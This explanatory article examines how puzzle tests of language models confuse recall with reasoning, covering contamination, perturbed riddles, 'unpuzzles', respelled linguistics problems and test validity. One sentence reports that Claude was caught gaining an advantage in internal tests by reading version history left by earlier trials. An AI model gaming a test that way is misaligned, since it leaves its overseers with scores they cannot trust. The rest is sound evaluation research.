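# Puzzle tests of language models: what they show about recall and reasoning, and why the results are hard to interpret

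## What a puzzle test is meant to show about a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers and hobbyists often test them with puzzles, such as riddles, logic problems, chess positions and homemade games. A puzzle is short, anyone can check the answer, and most people have to think to find it, so testers tend to take a correct answer as a sign that the model worked something out. But the model may have met the puzzle during training and may only be reproducing the solution. For most models, nobody outside the company that made them can check whether the puzzle was in the training data.

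### Training, and what outsiders know about it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A company trains it on a huge body of text, cut into tokens, which are units about the size of a word or part of a word. In the first and largest stage, the training program compares the model's prediction for each token with the actual token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. For OpenAI's systems, the text runs to trillions of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Later stages adjust the weights further, using answers that people have written or rated and problems that a computer can mark. The data includes nothing written after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Once training ends, the model has no copy of the text to consult, so whatever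 it retains of the text is in the weights.

A language model can learn anything from the rules of grammar to a whole passage, word for word, from its training data. To look for memorised passages, researchers give a model the opening of a text from that data and compare its continuation with the original. A match is not conclusive. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can sometimes complete a passage from its general grasp of the language, much as anyone can continue "Monday, Tuesday". The paper proposes counting a passage as memorised only if the model predicts it better than that general grasp would allow.

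Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants of them in the training data. The obvious way to rule it out is to search that data for the puzzle. A few models, such as the OLMo family, have public training data, but the leading commercial models do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the criteria and the list of companies had also changed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on.

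The companies have commercial and legal reasons for this secrecy. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) attributes it to competition and the wish to avoid liability, and *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) adds that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to say little. xAI, which makes the model Grok, is fighting California's disclosure law in a federal appeals court. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the company argues that an incomplete list of its sources could show competitors which data are worth gathering for their own models.

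That law, in force since January 2026, and a similar European Union rule require developers to publish summaries. In March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no European summary from any leading developer, but OpenAI has since published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Summaries are not much help in checking whether a model was trained on a particular puzzle. OpenAI's Californian summary lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Popular AI notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Readers can only presume that a riddle on the open web before the cutoff is probably in the training data.

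### Reasoning mode and the harness

Reasoning mode is one of two features of the test that affect what a model can do with a puzzle. In this mode, the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. The model produces each token with one pass through its network, and one pass does a limited amount of computation however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, May 2026), a guide for researchers, relies on theoretical results by Merrill and Sabharwal to describe this limit. A single pass is not expected to handle, in general, problems whose chain of dependent steps grows with the size of the input. The limit eases if the model can write down partial results and read them back. Under idealised assumptions, a model that writes t steps can simulate any computation of t steps. A model may therefore solve a puzzle with reasoning mode on that it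 fails with the mode off.

The other is the harness, the software that presents the puzzle to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember or use. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and collects the grades, from an agent harness, which lets the model act, for instance by calling a search engine or running code. Anyone who tests an "agent" is testing the model and its harness together, and on some puzzles, ARC-AGI among them, changing the harness has changed the score considerably. In the guide's terms, each attempt at a task is a trial, the complete record of a trial is its transcript, and the logic that scores the trial is a grader.

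### Routes to a correct answer

The logician Raymond Smullyan popularized puzzles about an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one puzzle of this type, Ann says of herself and Bob, "We are both knaves," and the solver has to say which each of them is. The answer is that Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight. A model could reach this answer in several ways.

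- By recall. The puzzle and its solution were in the training data, and the model produces the stored answer as it would produce the capital of France.
- By a known method. This puzzle is new to the model but the type is not, and the training data held plenty of worked examples. The model lists the four possible combinations, strikes out every one in which a speaker's words clash with the speaker's type, and reports what is left.
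- By retrieval, which here means fetching the answer during the test from outside the model. A web search finds a page with the solution, or the answer sits in a file within reach. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic caught Claude gaining an advantage by reading the version history that earlier trials had left behind.
- By luck. There are four possible answers, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If the tester allows four attempts and counts any success, blind guessing passes 68% of the time.
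- By reasoning about this problem. Ann cannot be a knight, because a knight would never call herself a knave. So she is a knave and her statement is false. They are not both knaves, and since Ann is one, Bob must be a knight.

(Usage varies. Many papers write "retrieval" for what is recall here, namely getting something out of the weights.)

The final answer is the same in every case, so a tester can learn very little from it alone and can learn more by changing the puzzle. Suppose Ann says, "At least one of us is a knave." She can't be a knave, because then her statement would be true, and knaves don't say true things. She must therefore be a knight, which makes her statement true and Bob a knave. Both parts of the answer are now reversed, so a model that recalls the old answer gets the new puzzle wrong.

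A controlled change of this kind is called a perturbation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models sometimes answered mathematics questions correctly even when all their written reasoning was removed. The models could have worked out the answers without writing the steps, or they could have recalled them. To help distinguish these explanations, the study both edited questions to change their meaning and paraphrased them. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. A model that relies on recall may repeat the old answer after the meaning changes, or fail on a paraphrase because it depends on the familiar wording.

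A tester can't use the changed puzzle to distinguish reasoning from applying a known method, though, because listing four combinations works just as well on Ann's second statement as on her first. The tester needs a problem that the standard method doesn't fit, and such problems are harder to write.

### How the May 2026 guide defines reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues define the categories somewhat differently. Memorization is the capacity to reproduce a token sequence from training almost exactly, and it usually survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension means answering from learned associations that still hold when the wording is paraphrased. Their example is a multiple-choice question about where Sammy should go to find people. A model can pick the right option from the link between "people" and "populated areas" alone, without any intermediate steps.

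Reasoning is what remains, and they define it as a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. In their formal version, a system starts from an input x and moves through states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, until a test H(x, sₖ) shows that it has reached the goal. Both the choice of the next step and the moment of stopping must depend on what the system has found so far, so taking several steps is not enough. The argument about Ann fits this definition because the contradiction in "Ann is a knight" leads the solver to the other case. Read strictly, the definition excludes checking all four combinations in a fixed order, although a logician would accept that as a proof. This is an awkward result for the definition and a reason to keep "known method" as a separate category.

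The definition does help with contamination, which the guide divides into two kinds. If the test items or near copies were in the training data, the test can end up measuring memorization. The problem is milder if the data held only many other examples of the same task. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason about the fourth, but after ten thousand it may solve the next one by pattern completion. A newly written puzzle of a familiar type may therefore require very little reasoning, even if neither the puzzle nor a near copy was in the training data.

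Since a right answer fits all of these accounts, Nwadike and colleagues want claims about reasoning to rest on the steps as well. They grade the evidence in levels:

- Level 0 is the final answer only.
- Level 1 adds a written trace of the steps, which nobody has checked.
- Level 2 adds a check of each step. If one step in a four-step trace is wrong, that trace has a step validity of 75%, but it counts as zero towards the rate of fully verified solutions.

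Another recommended check is to alter the model's written reasoning. If someone changes "Ann is a knave" to "Ann is a knight" halfway through and the final answer stays the same, the written steps probably had little effect on that answer.

This last check addresses a serious objection to the whole approach, which the guide also discusses. In some experiments, large edits to a model's stated reasoning barely changed its answer, so the trace may be an explanation made up afterwards. Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure and improve the faithfulness of traces rather than give up on them. Anthropic gives its engineers nearly the opposite advice, which is to grade what the agent produced and not the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer wants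 to know whether the product works, while someone using a puzzle to study reasoning needs to know how the model reached its answer.

### The objection that recall and reasoning are ends of a scale

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue in *Beyond Memorization* that the distinction between memorization and reasoning is too coarse for newer models. They say a model often recognises a problem as a variant of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. They treat memorization as the extreme case, in which the model has seen that exact problem before.

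Gabay and colleagues tested language models with puzzles about who knows what. In the best known, Muddy Children, each child sees the other children's foreheads but not its own. A father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, and the children work out whether their own is muddy from what the others say in successive rounds. The researchers used three classic stories and wrote four new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to learn who has reached a final. Each story had a symmetric version, in which everyone sees everyone else, and an asymmetric version, in which each person sees a random selection of the others. Most of the models they analysed still solved the symmetric puzzles under the new stories, but accuracy fell sharply for all of these models on the asymmetric puzzles.

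The models did much worse on puzzles with a new structure but only slightly worse when just the story changed, which looks more like applying a known method than recalling an answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure cleanly, because the asymmetric puzzles also take more work. The symmetric ones reduce to a short formula. In the asymmetric ones, the announcement that at least 8 of 10 people have the status in question leaves 56 possible arrangements to track over three rounds. Some of the drop may come from that extra work. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind those of late 2026.

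Evidence from inside the models also points to a scale between recall and reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split some of the weight matrices of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model into components and ranked these by how strongly the model's average prediction error depends on each. Components that many different inputs share rank higher than those that serve a few particular texts. They then removed the low-ranking components and tested the model again. It kept 95–106% of its earlier performance on logic, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, 66–74% on mathematics, and only 3–16% on memorised passages.

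Surprisingly, the edit can disrupt arithmetic. In one example about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, including 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of the original's 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether a model of this size has memorised its sums or computes them with narrow, specialised machinery. Either way, a puzzle solution that looks like one piece of reasoning can depend on parts of the model that behave more like recall.

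A task can also move along the scale. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) proposes that a model in training first learns a skill through written steps and can later perform it without them. The ends of the scale do seem distinct, though. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts an earlier finding by Hong and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activity can separate inputs that call for reasoning from inputs that call for factual recall. So the objection is probably right about the mechanisms, but the labels remain useful for puzzle tests because they lead to different predictions about what happens when the puzzle changes.

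### Routes to a wrong answer

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, which is the conclusion people usually draw. It may also have misread the input, for example by taking "both" to mean "at least one" or by misreading a picture of a board. If the riddle was altered, the model may have answered the famous version even though it could solve the new one. The tester's token limit may have cut the model off before it reached an answer, or the harness may have dropped earlier moves from its context, so that it had to continue without them.

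A model can also fail because the test is flawed. If Ann says "I am a knave", the puzzle has no solution, since neither a knight nor a knave could say it. Anthropic describes a subtler case from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in which a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looks in one particular place. An agent can do what the task asks and still fail. A grader that looks for the words "Ann is a knave, Bob is a knight" will also reject "only Bob is truthful", which is the same answer.

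Faults in a test can greatly lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic found ambiguous tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed. Its rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard for the model.

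### How far one answer should move an opinion

A calculation with invented numbers shows why altered puzzles are stronger evidence than famous ones. Suppose a tester considers only two explanations, recall and reasoning, and starts at even odds. On a famous puzzle, a model that relies on recall succeeds 95% of the time and one that reasons succeeds 80% of the time. If the model answers correctly, the odds of recall against reasoning become 95 to 80. The tester has learned almost nothing, because the probability of recall has risen only from 50% to 95/175, or 54%.

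On an altered version, a model that relies on recall would answer correctly only 10% of the time, and one that reasons would do so 75% of the time. Starting again from even odds, a correct answer lowers the probability that the model relied on recall to 10/85, or about 12%.

| Puzzle (invented numbers) | Success by recall | Success by reasoning | Probability of recall after a correct answer | Probability of recall after a wrong answer |
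|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Altered | 10% | 75% | 12% | 78% |

The conclusion also depends on how likely the reader thought recall was beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure of recall would still be 55% sure after the model answered the altered puzzle correctly, so two people can reason correctly from the same result and still disagree.

The 78% in the last column holds only if the test works. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects half of all correct answers. A wrong mark on the altered puzzle then raises the probability of recall only to 60%, while a correct mark still lowers it to 12%. Random faults of this kind weaken the evidence from failures but not from successes. If the tester adds use of a known method as a third explanation, with the same 75% success rate as reasoning, a correct answer makes recall less likely but does not favor either of the other two.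 In a real test nobody knows these percentages, and chance can also affect the result of a single trial.

### Construct validity

Testers usually want to draw conclusions about more than one puzzle, so they need comparable scores. A human baseline is the score people get on the same test, and it depends on who took the test and under what conditions. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rose from 40% to over 80% in about a year, which brought the test close to saturation.

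Even a test with a good baseline and room for higher scores may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something, such as a personality trait, that can't be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities the same way, drawing on Cronbach and Meehl's original 1955 formulation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several things to check, which a test of knight-and-knave puzzles can illustrate. The test has face validity because it looks like a test of reasoning. Its content validity is poor if "reasoning" is supposed to include planning or working with uncertain evidence, because the puzzles contain neither. For convergent validity, models that do well on it should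 also do well on other tests of logical reasoning. For discriminant validity, the scores should not follow something else instead, such as the number of puzzle books in the training data.

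## Known riddles and language puzzles, altered or disguised

A tester who suspects that a model has memorized a puzzle can alter the puzzle or disguise it. An altered puzzle looks familiar but has new content that makes the famous answer wrong. A disguised puzzle has the same content and answer as the original, but it probably doesn't look like anything the model has seen.

Altering a known puzzle is a good way to expose recall, because a model that repeats the original answer makes a recognisable mistake. If the change also makes the puzzle easier, added difficulty can't explain the failure. But the model may instead have treated the change as a typing error and answered the question the user seemed to have meant, or it may have learned to treat anything phrased like a riddle as a trick question, without recalling this particular one. A correct answer shows that the model didn't just repeat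 the original answer, though it may still have used a known method.

Disguising a puzzle tests whether a model's success depends on the familiar wording. If the model scores just as well on the disguised version, its success doesn't depend on that wording. A lower score has two possible explanations: the disguise removed something the model knew, or it made the puzzle harder to work with. Testing people who have never seen the puzzle can help separate the two. They have nothing to recall, so any drop in their scores comes from the added difficulty. It is less clear whether a disguise makes a puzzle as much harder for a model as it does for a person.

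### Riddles with the trick taken out

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, altered 30 riddles from the internet so that they no longer contained a trick. In one example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, three days after he arrived. (The test itself uses a version with Sunday and a single night.) In another riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

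The Princeton University researchers call these altered questions "riddle riddles". They put all 60 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each question ten times, always in a fresh conversation, which gave 5,400 answers. The researchers asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers against a key and recorded whether each one took the question literally or looked for a trick. A person independently graded 240 answers and mostly agreed with Sonnet's grades.

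A hundred people from Princeton's pool of volunteers also took part. Each wrote answers to three real riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while the people answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Of the models' mistakes on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating a straightforward question as if it had a trick. Of the people's mistakes on real riddles, 57.6% came from taking the question too literally.

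People's and models' scores on the real riddles aren't directly comparable. The models had probably been trained on many of the riddles, whereas the researchers discarded only eight of the people's 600 answers because the person already knew the riddle. The altered riddles make a fairer comparison, but the conditions still differed. A model was given each question separately, while each person answered a mix of real and altered riddles in one sitting, so someone who had just answered a plain question had a hint that not every question was a trick.

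### Testing for memorised text

To find out which riddles the models had memorized, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle's words and asked it to continue the text word for word. They scored the continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the original, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. The share of the riddle given matters because 20% is often too little for a model to identify the riddle, while at 60% the remainder is mostly a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which any model can guess.

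All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo). There were other riddles that no model could complete. The table gives each model's rounded results.

| Model | Real riddles completed near-verbatim | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
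| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

Models that completed more riddles also solved more of the real ones. This is weak evidence, since a more capable model may be better at both. But when a model had memorized a riddle's text better, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. General ability can't easily explain this difference, because it should help with both versions.

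The effects are moderate. When a model's similarity score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the real riddle and 0.76 times as high on the altered one. For an altered riddle with a 50% chance of a correct answer, this means a fall to 43%. By extrapolation, a score two standard deviations lower than the starting point would correspond to about 63%, still far below the 85% for real riddles. The true effect may be larger, because one completion per riddle is a rough measure. The test also measures how well a model reproduces the riddle's wording, which is only indirect evidence that it has stored the answer. Still, memorised text probably accounts for only part of the gap between real and altered riddles.

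### Other explanations for the drop

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are the main challenge to the idea that memorisation causes the failure. It completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it answered 86% of the altered ones correctly, against 35% for Opus. No other model got above 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in about 3% of its answers to altered riddles, while every other model did so in more than a third. So a model can know the original riddle and still notice that the new one is different. Google may have trained Gemini to read questions more carefully. Users have also shared altered riddles online for years, so some may have been in its training data.

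Another possible explanation is reasoning mode. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model had it on, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen, whose long answers kept running into a time limit. They left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does some thinking by default, that could explain its score, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of only 47% would then need explaining.

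The models did worse on altered riddles than on real ones under both a strict and a lenient answer key, so the choice of key doesn't explain the result. The researchers had registered a plan to accept one answer per question, but while grading they noticed that some altered riddles have a defensible clever answer. For example, the cowboy who rides in on Sunday and out on Monday may have a horse called Sunday. The researchers therefore used the lenient key for their main figures, which raised people's scores on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

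I find it harder to dismiss the possibility that the questions themselves invite a trick.

People don't normally ask how a man could arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday, so a reader may reasonably suspect a hidden catch or a misprint. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that expecting a trick is statistically sensible because nearly all riddle-like questions online contain one. They reply that, whatever one calls the habit, the models still fail to check whether this question needs a trick.

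That reply is a fair criticism of the models, but it leaves open whether they were recalling an answer. The grading put repeating the old answer and inventing a new trick in the same category, though only the first is recall. It is also unclear whether the models failed to find the plain answer or rejected it as too obvious to be the intended one. Warning the models that some of the questions have no trick would help to separate these two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

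### Does reasoning mode close the gap?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs with reasoning mode on. The closest substitute is a study of older models by Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious, and they call the edited versions "unpuzzles".

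One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons matched, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference must have started as a multiple of three. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three, so it can't happen. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings every chameleon is maroon.

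OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% of the puzzles and 74% of the unpuzzles. Three other reasoning models had larger drops: Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 63%, o1 from 87% to 60%, and DeepSeek's R1 from 88% to 60%. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, fell from 75% to 20%. The reasoning models' smaller drops may not be due to reasoning mode, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only about as much as o1 with its thinking switched off. The closest comparison of one model with and without the mode used a subset of 64 unpuzzles with simple answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53% of them, and its thinking variant solved 36%.

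Malek and colleagues also made disguised versions of the same 64, which combine the two kinds of change. The chameleons became supporters of three football clubs who switch sides when they meet, and the answer was just as obvious as before. All nine models scored higher on these than on the unpuzzles, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. For a single model, 5 points is only about three questions, but the consistency across models suggests that resemblance to the famous puzzles caused some of the errors on the unpuzzles. It didn't cause all of them, as o1 still got only 59% of the disguised versions right.

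The written solutions give more direct evidence of recall. Four people read them and found material from the original puzzles in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to unpuzzles. Of those 38, 22 nearly repeated the original solution and gave a wrong answer. A grader who looked only at final answers would miss recall in solutions that reach the right answer. On the chameleon puzzle, for example, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the argument about remainders without pointing out that two of the colours could pair off.

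There is also evidence that reasoning mode can make models do worse on altered problems. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered competition mathematics problems and famous puzzles. In the rabbit-breeding problem that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, they made the first pair permanently infertile. A model without reasoning mode answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and used the Fibonacci numbers. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 42%, against 46% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

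*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also tested 11 models on altered logic puzzles. It found that prompts asking for structured thinking reliably improve the results but do not close the gap. Reasoning mode would therefore probably have raised some of the scores in the Princeton study, but these results give little reason to expect that it would have removed the drop for every model. All these results come from models of 2025 or earlier, which the models of late 2026 far surpass.

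### Language puzzles in a new spelling

In a typical problem from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, the solver gets some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, works out the rules, and translates new sentences. The problems require no prior knowledge of the language, but a language model may have it anyway and can then translate without the reasoning the problem is supposed to require.

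Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, disguised 82 of these problems by respelling the foreign language. The solution often depends on how the sounds relate to each other, so they couldn't shuffle the letters at random. For example, the Turkish suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız (with a dotless ı) after a or ı. The two vowels in each pair have the same lip shape and tongue position. If the respelling exchanges the pair e, i with the pair o, u, *evsiz* ("homeless") becomes *ovsuz*, and the suffix still fits the vowel before it. If it exchanges only e and a, the word becomes *avsiz*. This pairs a with i, which has a different tongue position, and makes the rule much harder to find.

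Experts therefore wrote separate rules for each problem specifying which letters could be swapped. They treated combinations such as the English "th" as single units and left personal names and helpful loanwords unchanged. Each problem had up to six respelled versions. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the solution.

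The best models got about 59% of the answers right in the original spelling, and no model got more than 48% in the new spelling. The grading gives no credit for near misses, so Claude Opus 4.1 scored nothing for translating "your iguana" into the Ulwa language as *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama*. Reasoning mode clearly helped on the respelled problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with thinking on and 30% with it off.

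To check that the respelling blocks prior knowledge, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems and asked the questions anyway. Excluding digits, single letters and yes-or-no answers, which are easy to guess, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got about 7% right in the original spelling and about 1% in the new one. In one case it was asked to translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh and did so correctly. This takes knowledge of Welsh, which is different from having memorised the puzzle. The researchers also tested some of the models on five problems from the 2025 competition before these appeared online, and respelling lowered the models' scores by a similar amount. The models couldn't have been recalling published answers, so knowledge of the languages is a more likely explanation, though five problems is a small sample.

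In a later study, *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted one example from each of 53 problems from the same competition. In a problem about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti*, meaning "is". Without that example, two of the questions should be impossible to answer. The researchers told GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write "N/A" if they lacked the information. Across 106 altered problems, the deletions led GPT-5.4 to abstain on none, Gemini on two and Claude on 21. Claude abstained about as often when the deleted example was chosen at random.

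Majmudar and Filatova also found that Gemini scored at least as well on 21 problems after a deletion that Gemini itself, acting as a judge, had said made them unsolvable. On a problem about Cherokee, its score rose from 70% to 90%. This is less striking than it sounds because a deletion usually affects only some of the questions in a problem, and the score covers all of them. Each model also attempted each version only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Their method also treats a word as lost if it appears nowhere else, even when a solver could rebuild it from parts of other words. The failure to abstain is better supported, and it shows that a model's willingness to answer is little indication of whether a puzzle contains enough information to solve it.

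### Whether the new spelling makes the puzzle harder

The drop from 59% to 48% measures lost knowledge only if the respelled problems are as hard as the originals. They seem to be slightly harder for people. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom received either an original or a respelled version, and those given respelled versions scored 5.7 points lower. On the same six problems, the models' average score fell by 8.6 points, but the reasoning models' scores fell by only 5.8, about the same as the people's.

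So on these six problems, there is no sign that the reasoning models relied on knowledge of the languages more than people did. One can't simply subtract 5.7 from the 11-point drop on the full test, because the other problems are mostly harder, and odd spelling may lower scores more on harder problems.

Respelling can also cause a problem for models that people don't have, because models read text as tokens, which are split according to which letter sequences are common. A familiar Finnish word may be one or two tokens that roughly match its meaningful parts. Respelled, it may break into many short pieces that don't match those parts. Khouja and colleagues tested whether this matters by forcing Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, to read the foreign words one character at a time. Its score fell from 8.7% to 5.3% on the original problems and from 5.0% to 3.5% on the respelled ones. They argue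 that if bad token boundaries were the only problem, splitting the words regularly should have helped. But scores this low leave little room to detect an effect, and the result may not carry over to stronger models. Majmudar and Filatova cite a 2025 study by Choudhary and colleagues in which marking the boundaries between the parts of words did help models solve such puzzles.

The size of the drop also depends on the language. It averaged 59 points each for a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and 57 for an Italian one. Among the harder problems, it tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. We would expect this if models rely on knowledge of the languages, since they are trained on more Italian than Ulwa. But we would also expect it from the way text is split into tokens. The program that splits it was trained on far more Italian too, so respelling Italian spoils more useful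 tokens than respelling Ulwa does. The control with missing information is better evidence, because it leaves the model nothing to work out and difficulty hardly matters. Together, the results make it likely that knowledge of the languages raises the original scores, but they don't show how much of the 11 points it accounts for.

### Separating the look of a puzzle from its difficulty

Three other studies vary the look of a puzzle more systematically. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, based their Mystery-Zebra test on two famous grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, owns which pet, and so on. They replaced the contents of one category, then two, up to all five, but kept the logic of the clues the same. For example, drinks might become hobbies.

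OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the grid almost perfectly on the original version of one of the two puzzles. Their scores fell as more categories were changed, and with all five replaced, they were close to the 20% expected from random placement. The reasoning model R1 held up until two categories had changed, then declined too. One unlucky choice of words would not easily explain such a gradual decline. However, most models did better on the other puzzle after Beyer and Reed had rephrased its clues in a uniform style than they did with the wording found online, which simple recall of the online text doesn't explain.

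*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more than 5,000 variants of ten logic games, including Sudoku and Minesweeper. Some variants are larger or have looser clues, some have an unusual form or rule, and some have no solution. All 21 models, run with reasoning mode on where available, did worse on the variants than on the standard games. Added complexity caused most of the drop, so when a study changes both the look of a puzzle and its difficulty, lower scores may reflect the difficulty rather than the new look. The researchers also capped the length of the models' reasoning and counted unfinished attempts as failures, so some of the losses on larger puzzles may come from the cap.

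One variant of Minesweeper better separates unfamiliarity from difficulty. Each number in it counts neighbouring clusters of mines instead of single mines. A standard solving program needs fewer decisions for this variant than for the ordinary game, but the models did worse on it. Liang and colleagues attribute this to reliance on familiar patterns. Tracking which mines touch each other may also take a model a lot of work that the program's count of decisions doesn't measure.

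In their puzzles about who knows what, Gabay and colleagues combine both classic and new stories with each of two levels of difficulty. Every story uses the same 100 sets of numbers at each level, so two puzzles at the same level can differ only in the story. When the reasoning was hard, whether a familiar story helped or hurt depended on the model. GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories, while GPT-5 did better with the new ones, scoring 0.56 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic stories brought up misleading associations, much as the famous riddles seem to have done in the Princeton study.

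The grid leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 46% on the easy version of Muddy Children, where guessing between "yes" and "no" would give 50%. The prompt required models to write the answer first and explain it afterwards, and the grading counted only the first line. A model without reasoning mode therefore had to answer before writing out any steps. If Opus 4.6 ran that way, its score is weak evidence of whether it can solve the puzzle.

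## Puzzles for which the training data are known

In the studies of altered riddles and respelled language problems, researchers had to infer from a model's answers what was in its training data. Researchers can avoid this by training a model themselves on puzzles they have chosen. They can then compare its score on those puzzles with its scores on slightly changed copies and on new puzzles of the same kind, knowing that the model was not trained on either.

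However, these models are small or trained for a single task, because few outsiders can afford to train anything like a leading commercial model. Size matters because it can affect how much a model memorises. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites a finding by Tirumala and colleagues that large models can memorise substantial portions of their training data without the usual signs of overfitting (fitting the training data at the expense of performance on new data). A controlled experiment can therefore show what mixture of recall and reasoning training produces in one model, but a model hundreds of times larger may have a different mixture.

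### Knights and knaves by the thousand

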